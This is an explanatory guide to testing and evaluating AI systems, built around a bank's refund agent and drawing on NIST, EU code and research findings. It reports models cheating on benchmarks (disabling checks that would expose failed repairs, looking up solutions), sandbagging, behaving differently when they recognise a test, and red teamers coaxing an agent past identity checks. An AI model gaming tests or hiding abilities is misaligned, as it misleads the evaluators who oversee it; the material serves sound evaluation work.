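| Benchmarks | How often a model succeeds at a fixed set of tasks, and whether a new version does better | Failures for which nobody wrote a task | Ask 1,000 refund questions with agreed answers |
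| Red teaming | That a failure is possible, and how to cause it | How often it happens in ordinary use, or that no other weakness exists | Pay people to try to talk the agent out of the identity check |
| Uplift studies | How much better people do a task with the AI than without it | Effects on other kinds of people and tasks | Compare customers who use the agent with customers who phone |
| Trials in realistic use | What ordinary users do, and how the system affects them | Rare failures and determined attacks | Offer the agent to 500 employees who bank there |
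| Whole-system tests | Whether the components and the human overseers together prevent harm | What happens under conditions that nobody simulated | Switch off the identity service, and put false claims in the reviewers' queue |

Benchmarks are popular because a team can rerun them cheaply and compare the scores. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, reports that organisations increasingly use them for decisions about buying and deploying AI, particularly when time or money is short. A benchmark could include a question about whether the bank's model may pay a refund before the identity check, which tests whether the model can state the rule. The model might answer correctly but still break the rule after a customer has pleaded with it for twelve messages.

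Red teaming can find a route that nobody put in the scenarios, which the bank can then close. It doesn't measure how often customers would find that route. Suppose the bank's red team gets an unverified payment in three of 200 attempts. The 1.5% success rate doesn't apply to customers, because the attackers chose their wording for its chance of success. A failure to break in doesn't prove the system is secure either, since the next team may have more skill or time. The testers don't have to cause real harm. In ARIA, NIST had red teamers try to extract plot twists as a stand-in for private or dangerous information. The bank can give its red team invented customers with test accounts.

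In an uplift study, researchers typically assign people at random to attempt a task with or without the AI, then compare the two groups. Such studies matter most to developers of general-purpose models, who need to know whether a model would help a novice do something dangerous. An uplift study can test directly whether a model's knowledge of virology, for example, gets a novice further than a search engine does, while a benchmark can only measure how much the model knows. The study will probably have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and it may have few participants, so its result may not carry over to a determined group with months to work.

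ARIA provides some evidence of how much the choice of method matters. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST put through three kinds of test. According to NIST's evaluation plan, model testing was meant to confirm the capabilities claimed for an application, red teaming to find possible harms and strain the safeguards, and field testing to show the effects of regular use in near-real conditions. NIST published example risk scores out of 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

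| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The model tests alone would have made the travel planner look almost free of risk. The meal planner did much worse in the model tests than in the field tests. The methods can therefore disagree about the same application, but the scores don't show which method is right. Each application's combined score is the worst of its three results, so a good result from one method could not offset a bad result from another. NIST warns against comparing the applications because they did different tasks. The model tests also used only three to eight prompts per task, so different prompts might have produced a different pattern.

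Methods can also build on one another. NIST gives the example of interviewing users and then running a benchmark against the needs they describe. The bank could interview customers who don't own a mobile phone, then turn their problems into test cases.

The bank's human reviewers need testing too, because it relies on them to stop doubtful refunds. Under the map function, NIST expects an organisation to define and document its processes for human oversight, but a documented process may not work. If two reviewers share 400 requests in an eight-hour day, they have less than two and a half minutes for each one. A reviewer who has just approved 150 genuine claims may no longer be reading closely. The bank can add 50 false claims to the queue over a month and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers can't stop payments they never see, so the bank should also check whether the agent passes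 such claims to them.

### Why testing only the model is not enough

Software testers usually work at several *test levels*, each covering a larger part of the product. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, the software-testing standards that TS 42119-2 applies to AI, recognises these common ones:

- **Unit testing** checks one component by itself.
- **Integration testing** checks how components work together.
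- **System testing** checks the complete product.
- **Acceptance testing** checks whether the product meets the needs of the people who will use or buy it.

ISO/IEC supplements the levels with specialist types of test for data quality and for AI models, which ordinary programs don't contain.

The silent timeout shows why the levels matter. When testers examine the identity service alone, it correctly returns "verified" or "not verified". The model also passes when tested alone, because it declines to pay whenever it receives "not verified". The fault is in the software between them, which turns a missing reply into an empty message. An integration test that interrupts the identity service would reveal the fault, but tests of the model alone would miss it because they don't run that software.

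Testing a model alone can also overstate the danger, because the rest of the system may prevent the model's failures from doing harm. Suppose the stranded traveller's story gets the model to send an unverified payment instruction one time in 50. If the payment service rejects any instruction without a verified identity, the bank will lose no money.

NIST warns in its outline for a TEVV standard that a component that works well in one evaluation may perform differently in deployment, because people interact with it differently there. According to the EU code's recitals, model developers should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. Tests at lower levels are still worth running because they are usually cheaper and make faults easier to locate. If a system test produces three unverified payments, the bank still has to find out whether the model, the connecting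 software or the customer records caused them.

### The TEVV-Athlon method

NIST's draft AI 200-2 turns this kind of planning into a method with four stages. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives their names, which the bank could apply as follows:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The bank writes down what it needs to know about unverified payments and organises the evaluation around that objective.
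2. **Define and construct.** It defines an unverified payment, chooses its methods and prepares the test accounts.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It combines the results, looks for weaknesses in them and works out what they mean for the decision to launch.

NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon, a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. At the bank, Events could include a day of red teaming and a simulated outage. Tools could include a customer questionnaire and a program that compares the payment and identity logs. "Payments without a check" and "valid refunds refused" could be Blocks, both related to the concept of a secure and usable refund service. Like a decathlon, the assessment draws on several events, so the bank need not rely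 on a single score.

Marks, a risk and compliance adviser, thinks it is good that the draft has no standard list of tests, but without one the bank can choose Events that its agent is likely to pass. Marks would ask anyone presenting results what they were trying to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they did not test.

### What the plan leaves out, and how scoping goes wrong

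Marks's last question belongs in the plan itself, because MEASURE 1.1 includes the record of unmeasured risks described earlier. Because of the cost, the bank might test the agent only in English and Spanish and have staff handle conversations in other languages. It also has no practical way to measure before launch whether customers will get used to typing security codes into chat windows, since that habit could take months to develop and its effects might appear only in other companies' fraud figures. A useful entry in the plan gives the reason for the gap, what the bank will do instead, and the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk.

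Some risks are missing from the plan because nobody thought of them. Samwald and colleagues therefore require open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of only running prepared cases. The bank could reserve a tenth of its testing time for this.

A more common mistake is to test what is easy to score. Suppose the bank already has a licence for a benchmark of 10,000 automatically marked banking questions, none of which involves a payment. The agent scores 97%, and the figure goes on the first page of the report to the board. The team overlooked unverified payments because it started with the test it had and then wrote an objective to fit. In NIST's draft guidelines on benchmarks, evaluators define the objective before they choose a benchmark.

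Marks reports that the TEVV-Athlon draft warns of Goodhart's law, that a good measure can stop being good when it becomes a target. If the bank rewards its engineers for having no unverified payments, their easiest solution is to make the agent refuse whenever the identity check takes more than a few seconds. This is part of the reason the bank's objective includes wrongly refused refunds.

The bank may also take the scope of its testing from a supplier. The model's developer might provide a long report on whether the model refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Those results may be sound, but the developer has never seen the bank's payment service. Marks advises customers to ask whether a vendor's results are relevant to the way they intend to use the AI.

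Finally, an average score can hide failures among the people most at risk. Suppose 2% of the bank's conversations, or 1,000 a month, are with customers who can't receive text messages. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about ten of these. The agent could fail every one of those customers and still score 98%, so the plan has to list them as a separate group and include enough tests for them.

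## Running tests so that the results can be trusted

A sensible test plan can still produce a wrong score. The bank's refund agent might score 97% because its model saw the questions during training, or 60% because the test software cut off long answers. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers such errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in its July 2026 guide. Both documents focus on procedure, while the EU code of practice is more explicit about the standard a result must meet.

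### What rigour means

The code by Samwald and colleagues requires developers who sign it to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour". It divides this rigour into three properties and gives examples of evidence for each.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence the code suggests | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate within the test setting and free of faults in method that could undermine it | Large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, test items that stayed out of the training data, close inspection of outputs, agreement between human graders | Two employees separately re-mark 100 answers that the automatic grader has marked |
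| External validity | The result can stand in for behaviour outside the test | A description of the test environment, its variety and the ways it differs from real use | A list of differences, such as test customers who never misspell a word |
| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Peer review, a successful rerun by outsiders, secure release of data and code to the AI Office, use of public tools | A second team reruns the test from the written records alone |

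A test can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If the answer key gives the wrong refund deadline, every team that reruns the test will get the same wrong score. A score that is accurate and repeatable for neatly typed questions may not hold for questions that customers type on their phones in a queue.

External validity is the hardest of the three to establish. A list of differences between the test and real use shows that the developer looked for them, but not how much they change the result. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research institute RAND, collects practices for achieving the same three properties. It borrows from psychology, economics and biology because AI evaluation is still a young field.

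### Writing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test: which items it includes, how the software presents them to the model, and how it scores the answers. The bank has to settle these details before running the test, because small choices can change the score.

One such choice is how far to standardise the test when comparing two models. The network wants the same grader to score both models against the same criteria. The prompts may differ, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out whether a new model can replace the old one without other changes, the bank should keep its existing instructions. If it wants to know which model would do better after its engineers have adapted the instructions, the existing ones may put the new model at a disadvantage.

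The protocol also fixes the model's settings. *Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of words is, and *reasoning effort* controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Higher effort generally improves performance and costs more. If a bank tests its agent at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, it has tested a different system from the one its customers use.

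Another setting is the number of attempts. Under pass@5, a model passes an item if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds half the time on each attempt will pass about 97% of items. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can help with fraud, since fraudsters can keep trying, but a customer who asks once about a refund has a 50% chance of a good answer.

The network considers *preregistration* best practice. The team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the results report before it starts setting up the model for testing, which leaves less room for convenient decisions later. For example, an agent that answers 176 of 200 questions correctly scores 88%. If the team then decides that seven of the questions it missed were ambiguous and counts them as correct, it can report 91.5%. Even if those seven really were ambiguous, a rule written beforehand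 would also have applied to ambiguous questions the agent got right.

### Capability elicitation

A model may fail a task it is able to do because it refuses unnecessarily, misreads the required format or reaches its output limit. *Capability elicitation* means removing such obstacles by improving the instructions, providing tools, allowing more computation or training the model further, so that the test measures what the model can do. Doing too little of this is called *under-elicitation*.

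Under-elicitation matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities. If testers spend an afternoon on a model and conclude that it can't help with a cyberattack, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs, and a criminal group that has three months to work on it may then find better prompts. Samwald and colleagues therefore require elicitation to be at least state-of-the-art and, at a minimum, to match what the misusers in the developer's own scenarios could achieve. It must also match the tools the model will probably have in ordinary use. Developers must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

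The bank mostly wants to know how its agent will perform for customers, so it should test the exact configuration it plans to launch. But when its red team poses as a fraudster, three attempts to talk the agent out of the identity check are too few if a real fraudster would make 40.

Too much tuning on the same questions creates the opposite error. Suppose the bank's engineers try 20 versions of the agent's instructions on 100 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will probably score about 95% by luck. The engineers will choose that version and report a 5-point improvement that doesn't exist.

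The remedy is to tune on some items and report results on others. The network calls neglecting this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation, which nobody should look at during tuning. If the bank has 400 questions, it might have 100 left for the final test, where a score of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The percentages are rules of thumb, so a bank with few questions might tune on a smaller share or write more questions.

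A score alone doesn't show how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclosed about their elicitation with the code's requirements. The disclosures include flexible limits on how long a model could work in cyber tests, and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Details like these at least let an outside expert judge whether a determined attacker could have got more out of the model.

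### Keeping the answers away from the model

*Contamination* occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then recall answers that it couldn't have worked out. If half of the bank's 200 questions come from a public benchmark that the model has memorised, and it gets 80% of the others right, its score will be 90%. Testers can't tell from that score that the true figure for new questions is 80%.

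The simplest protection is to keep the questions or answers private. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary testing programme, AITE, that scores submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Developers of public benchmarks can include a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the files and exclude them from training. This works only if the companies look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it. NIST also suggests that benchmark developers could share written solutions only on request.

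Keeping test questions secret makes a result harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't check them. The EU code suggests releasing test data securely to the AI Office, which is one way round this. The bank could similarly let its auditor see the questions without publishing them.

A model with internet access can also look up answers during the test. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the AI 800-2 draft treats the decision to allow internet access as particularly consequential for this reason. Removing access prevents the model from looking up answers online but may make the test less realistic, for example if the bank's agent normally searches the web for exchange rates. The bank could instead give the agent a saved copy of the pages it needs.

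### Running the test and reading the transcripts

The network advises evaluators to begin with small runs on part of the data. Ten conversations may be enough to reveal that the software isn't saving the agent's payment instructions, so evaluators can fix the problem before running 3,000. They should keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and of any automatic grader's decisions. They should also record the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. A tag on each log shows whether it comes from a debugging run or the final test, so that nobody can later mix the two by accident or choose the better result.

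The logs matter because they can show that a model reached a correct score by the wrong method. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models, searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

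CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task properly. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, models succeeded in at least 0.1% of the logs by looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and in at least 0.2% by disabling checks that would have shown their repairs failed. The figure for web searches on Cybench, a set of security challenges, was 0.3%. The highest rate, 4.8%, came from an internal version of CVE-Bench, in which models crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specific weakness the task was about.

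These percentages are lower bounds, because CAISI could count only the cheating it found. Most are too small to change a conclusion, but 4.8 points could reverse the ranking of two similar models. NIST expects prevention to become more important as models get better at solving problems. It suggests measures such as closing loopholes in the task design and stating the rules clearly in the prompt.

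CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it gave AI reviewers a scoring guide with the known cheating risks for each benchmark, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains. These reviewers can also make mistakes. CAISI has since worked with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on a paper about building them. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes building a reviewer as a repeated cycle of design and validation.

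### When the grader is wrong

An automatic grader may compare an answer with an answer key, run checks on a program's output, or have another language model judge the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) gives two conditions for a sound test of an AI agent. *Task validity* means that an agent succeeds at the task only if it has the capability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success only when the agent has succeeded. A faulty grader breaks outcome validity even if the task is well chosen.

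Such faults can be extensive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications, so the paper used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' measured accuracy significantly. The agents' stated confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

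Even a fairly good grader is unreliable for finding rare failures. If it wrongly flags 2% of good conversations, and the agent fails in three conversations out of 3,000, people will have to check about 60 false alarms to find the failures, and the grader may not have flagged all three. The bank would therefore do better to count unverified payments from its logs and use the grader only for what can't be determined from them. The network recommends checking AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how often they agree.

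*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how researchers can keep an agent from influencing its own grading. In its benchmark, agents try to improve machine-learning models for science but can't see the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with a standard program instead of the first agent's code. A third agent, whose verdicts the researchers first checked against human ones, looks for signs of gaming in every transcript.

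### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. It might follow rules more carefully than usual, or hide an ability. In either case, an accurate record of what the model did in the test can mislead testers about what it will do after release. The bank would give its agent an obvious clue if every test customer were called "Test User" and had a balance of exactly $1,000.

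Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they might be under test. The network asks evaluators to report such remarks with the results and discuss how the model's suspicion could affect those results. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that a model didn't recognise the test, because it could do so without mentioning it, and measuring unspoken recognition is an open research problem. The bank can reduce the clues that a conversation is a test by using realistic names, balances and typing errors, but it can't demonstrate before launch that no clues remain. Later, it can compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar real conversations.

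### Debugging without favouring one answer

Some faults come from the service that runs the model. A provider may use a compressed version to save money, allow less text than the developer does, or misconfigure the format in which the model receives messages. These faults may not show up in the average score. The network therefore recommends running the exploratory items first and investigating any large difference from published results. Evaluators should then document each fault and decide which parts of the test to repeat.

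Choosing which transcripts to read can introduce bias. The network advises paying particular attention to failed and unusual runs, which helps to find formatting errors and needless refusals. But a team that reads only failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score, because cheating and overgenerous grading, which inflate it, appear among the successes. If the bank reads 50 failed conversations, it should also read a random sample of successful ones.

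### How much a number of trials can prove

Suppose the agent answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 90%. A different 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error, a measure of this variation, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200, or about 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting it to 2 points takes more than 800 questions.

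If a new version scores 93% on another 200 questions, the bank can't conclude that it is better, because the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 5.5 points. Giving both versions the same questions usually narrows the margin, since neither can then get an easier set.

This formula is useless when the agent makes no mistakes in the test, because it gives a margin of zero. The bank hopes to find no failures when it tests for unverified payments, but if it finds none, it still needs to know how high the true failure rate could be.

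Call the true failure rate p and the number of independent trials n. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The bank wants the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 3,000 trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so p is approximately 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show the rate of one in a billion required in aviation for catastrophic failures, it would need about three billion trials without a failure.

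An agent that is much better than required can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The bank could plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,750 trials to support the same claim. It has to decide this before testing starts. If it plans 3,000 trials and extends the test only after seeing a failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

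### Why repeating a prompt adds less evidence

The bank may have only 600 test prompts. Running each five times produces 3,000 conversations, but not 3,000 independent trials. If one wording never confuses the agent, running it four more times reveals little about other wordings.

Statisticians measure the problem by the correlation between runs of the same prompt. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that if one run of a prompt fails, another run of it has about a 50% chance of failing too. The bank divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per prompt and r is the correlation, to get the equivalent number of independent trials. With five runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,000 independent trials. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000.

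| Correlation between runs of a prompt | What 3,000 runs of 600 prompts are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 independent trials | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 independent trials | 3 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 600 independent trials | 5 in 1,000 |

At 5,000 refund requests a month, the upper bound is five unverified payments a month in the first row and 15 in the second. To restore the bound of 1 in 1,000 at a correlation of 0.5, the bank could write 1,800 prompts and run each five times, for 9,000 runs in all. It could get the same bound with a third of the runs by writing 3,000 different prompts and running each once.

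The division is an approximation, and the bank can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures. It could use the failures of an earlier version, or make the most cautious assumption and count only the prompts. Different prompts aren't always independent either. If an engineer writes 3,000 prompts by changing the names and amounts in 30 templates, the bank may have tested little more than 30 situations. The bound also doesn't apply to situations the prompts don't represent, such as a fraudster searching for a wording that works.

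### Separating the sources of variation

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, deals with the same issue for accuracy scores. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all questions like them. If an agent always gets the same 180 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 90%, with no uncertainty. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has a margin of error of about 4 points, because another set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

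Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying whether it is benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who wants the better model for new questions shouldn't rely on a difference in benchmark accuracy alone.

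The paper recommends a technique common in other fields, the *generalized linear mixed model*. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analysis estimates both from all the results. The technique treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. It can then separate the variation in scores caused by differences between questions from the variation caused by inconsistent answers to the same question.

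Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show that similar average scores can come from different patterns of error. A set of models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which tests whether models can tell if arguments are logically valid. Some penguin questions were much harder than others, but the models answered each one more consistently than they did the fallacies questions, which were closer in difficulty. If the bank's agent showed the penguin pattern, engineers could look for the hard questions and work on those. The fallacies pattern would be harder to fix, since the agent might get almost any question wrong on a given day.

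When their assumptions fit the data, these models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. They require more assumptions but provide ways to check some of them. Simple averages are less precise but still valid for estimating generalized accuracy, and they may be the safer choice for an organisation without a statistician, provided it reports the full margin of error.

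### Reliability as a separate result

Inconsistency is a problem in itself for anyone who depends on an agent, and Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that evaluators should measure it separately from accuracy. An early version of their study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and the version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference covers 15. They defined twelve metrics in four groups borrowed from safety-critical engineering: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

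Their main measure of consistency shows why accuracy isn't enough. For each task, they take the success rate over repeated runs, double it, subtract one and square the result. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents can both be 80% accurate but differ in consistency. If one always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, its consistency is 1, and the bank can send those 20 kinds of request to staff. If the other succeeds four times in five on every task, its consistency is 0.36, and the bank can't tell in advance which customers it will fail.

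Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 τ-bench tasks five times, along with 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and file handling. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were. They used an AI judge to check whether the agents broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

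Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules and gave more realistic estimates of their confidence, but they didn't consistently get better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. The most common violation on τ-bench, and one that should matter to the bank, was a wrong charge or refund.

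The study acknowledges that it used only two benchmarks, with one set-up for running the agents on each, and that its AI judge may be unreliable. With 26 tasks, even a score of 80% would have a margin of about 15 points, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. The newest models tested date from mid-2026. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is better supported than any ranking of individual models, because it appears across three companies' models and both benchmarks.

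In March 2026 the group used its early results to ask for changes to AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that NIST's own risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, while the draft concentrates on capability. The researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate test objective. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They would also add tests with altered prompts and conditions, and report the worst outcomes alongside the average.

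Their case is strongest for agents that act without supervision. A 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but it is harder to accept in the bank's agent, which sends money on its own. Repeating and varying every task multiplies the number of runs, which makes testing more expensive. A high reliability score can also mislead on its own. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent by the Princeton formula, so evaluators need to report accuracy too. Both problems seem manageable if the evaluator chooses the measures that matter for the use. For the bank, sensitivity to wording and the rate of rule violations probably matter more than whether the agent always takes its steps in the same order.

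NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. By early December 2026, it appeared not to have replied publicly to Princeton or issued a final version of AI 800-2. Its next draft in the area, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The international network's guide refers readers to the Princeton study on agent reliability but does not cover agent evaluations itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions to the Princeton scheme, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

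### Reporting what the test supports

The last part of AI 800-2 covers statistical analysis, sharing data and making qualified claims. NIST has observed that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty. Without them, readers can't tell a real improvement from chance.

A reader also needs to know what kind of claim the test was meant to support. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can plausibly do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models under equal conditions. Good evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for another. If a tester elicits a dangerous capability after two weeks of trying, this shows that the model has the capability, but not that the model is more dangerous than one tested for a day.

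Sharing transcripts lets other people look for errors that the evaluators missed. NIST says that sharing them also makes cheating easier to find and helps confirm that conditions were consistent. Publishing the method can also expose errors. Readers of an early version of the Princeton study found a mistake in the stated calculation of consistency, which was then corrected. The bank has good reason not to publish its tests, since fraudsters would read them, but it can show them to an auditor because the customers in them are invented.

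If its test goes well, the bank could report:

> Version 4.2 of the agent, connected to test copies of the identity and payment services, made no unverified payments in 3,000 simulated refund conversations. Each used a different prompt, which we selected at random from last year's customer requests. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for requests of this kind is below about 1 in 1,000. The test did not cover deliberate fraud, failures of the identity service, or languages other than English and Spanish.

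This is less impressive than "100% secure", which a careless author could have written from the same data. The bank's managers must also decide whether a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable, because the testers can't decide that for them.

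## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding on release

An acceptance criterion is a result that a system must reach before an organisation releases it or keeps it in use. From its test, the bank estimated that the rate of unverified payments in refund conversations was below about 1 in 1,000. Whether that rate is low enough depends on a limit the bank should have written down before the test began.

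### Why the limit comes before the result

Suppose the bank has set no limit in advance on how often the agent may pay without an identity check. On the Thursday before a launch announced for Monday, it learns that this happened in 6 of 3,000 conversations. Someone will argue, perhaps correctly, that this is only 0.2%, that most of those customers were probably genuine, and that staff make mistakes too. But everyone now knows which limits would let the launch go ahead, so nobody can tell whether they would have accepted 0.2% a month earlier.

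Testers also need the limit to plan their work, because a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials to check. The bank can still correct a limit that turns out to be wrong, provided it records why and someone outside the project agrees.

The European Commission's text of Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to set "probabilistic" thresholds in advance. This most naturally means limits on how often a system may fail, since nobody can show that a language model will never fail. The article gives no confidence level, so it leaves open how many trials a provider needs to show that it has met a threshold.

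NIST's generative AI profile has a similar but voluntary action, which myctrl.tools' online catalogue of controls reproduces in *GV-1.3-002*. Under it, organisations should set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them as part of a "go/no-go" procedure for approving deployment. Under outcome MANAGE 1.1 of NIST's main framework, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. The two answers can differ, since the bank's agent might handle refunds very well and still be too easy to steal from.

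### Risk tiers and safety margins

Developers who sign the EU code must set acceptance criteria and justify them. For each systemic risk, the code (Samwald et al.) requires *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached, and the developer must estimate when one of its models will reach it. Developers may use other kinds of criteria only where tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks that every signatory must assess.

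When comparing a model with its tiers, the developer must include a *safety margin*, a gap between the risk it has estimated and the most it would accept. The code sets no figure for this margin but lists the uncertainties to consider: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability, and users may find ways round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

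The developer's report to the AI Office must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. The bank could usefully do the same, for example by writing that its approval lapses if refund requests double or if it changes the supplier of its identity service.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, shows how one developer has defined what the code leaves open. A model reaches the second of OpenAI's three tiers for cyber offence if, for example, it lets small organisations automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI decides beforehand which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a tier. As part of its margin, it treats a model as over the threshold when it can't rule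 that out.

OpenAI's final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This would let OpenAI discount a test because it is faulty or because the result is unwelcome. Most of the tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory". The published document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the code's four compulsory risks, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

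### Four kinds of criterion

The bank's 1 in 1,000 is an absolute limit. The bank can derive it from the harm it is willing to risk, and it doesn't loosen when earlier versions or competitors do badly. But somebody has to choose the number, and a team can meet it by changing which conversations it counts. Fifty unverified payments in 5,000 refund conversations is a rate of 1 in 100. If the team divides the same 50 by all 50,000 of the month's conversations, most of which have nothing to do with refunds, the rate is 1 in 1,000.

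Comparing the new version with the previous one avoids the argument about numbers. The bank can run the same test on both, and customers already live with the old version's faults. But if each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, the tenth may be ten points worse than the original. A rule requiring "no significant decline" is also easier to pass with a smaller test, because small tests have wide margins of error. The bank would do better to name a fixed reference version and require evidence that the new one is at most, say, half a point worse.

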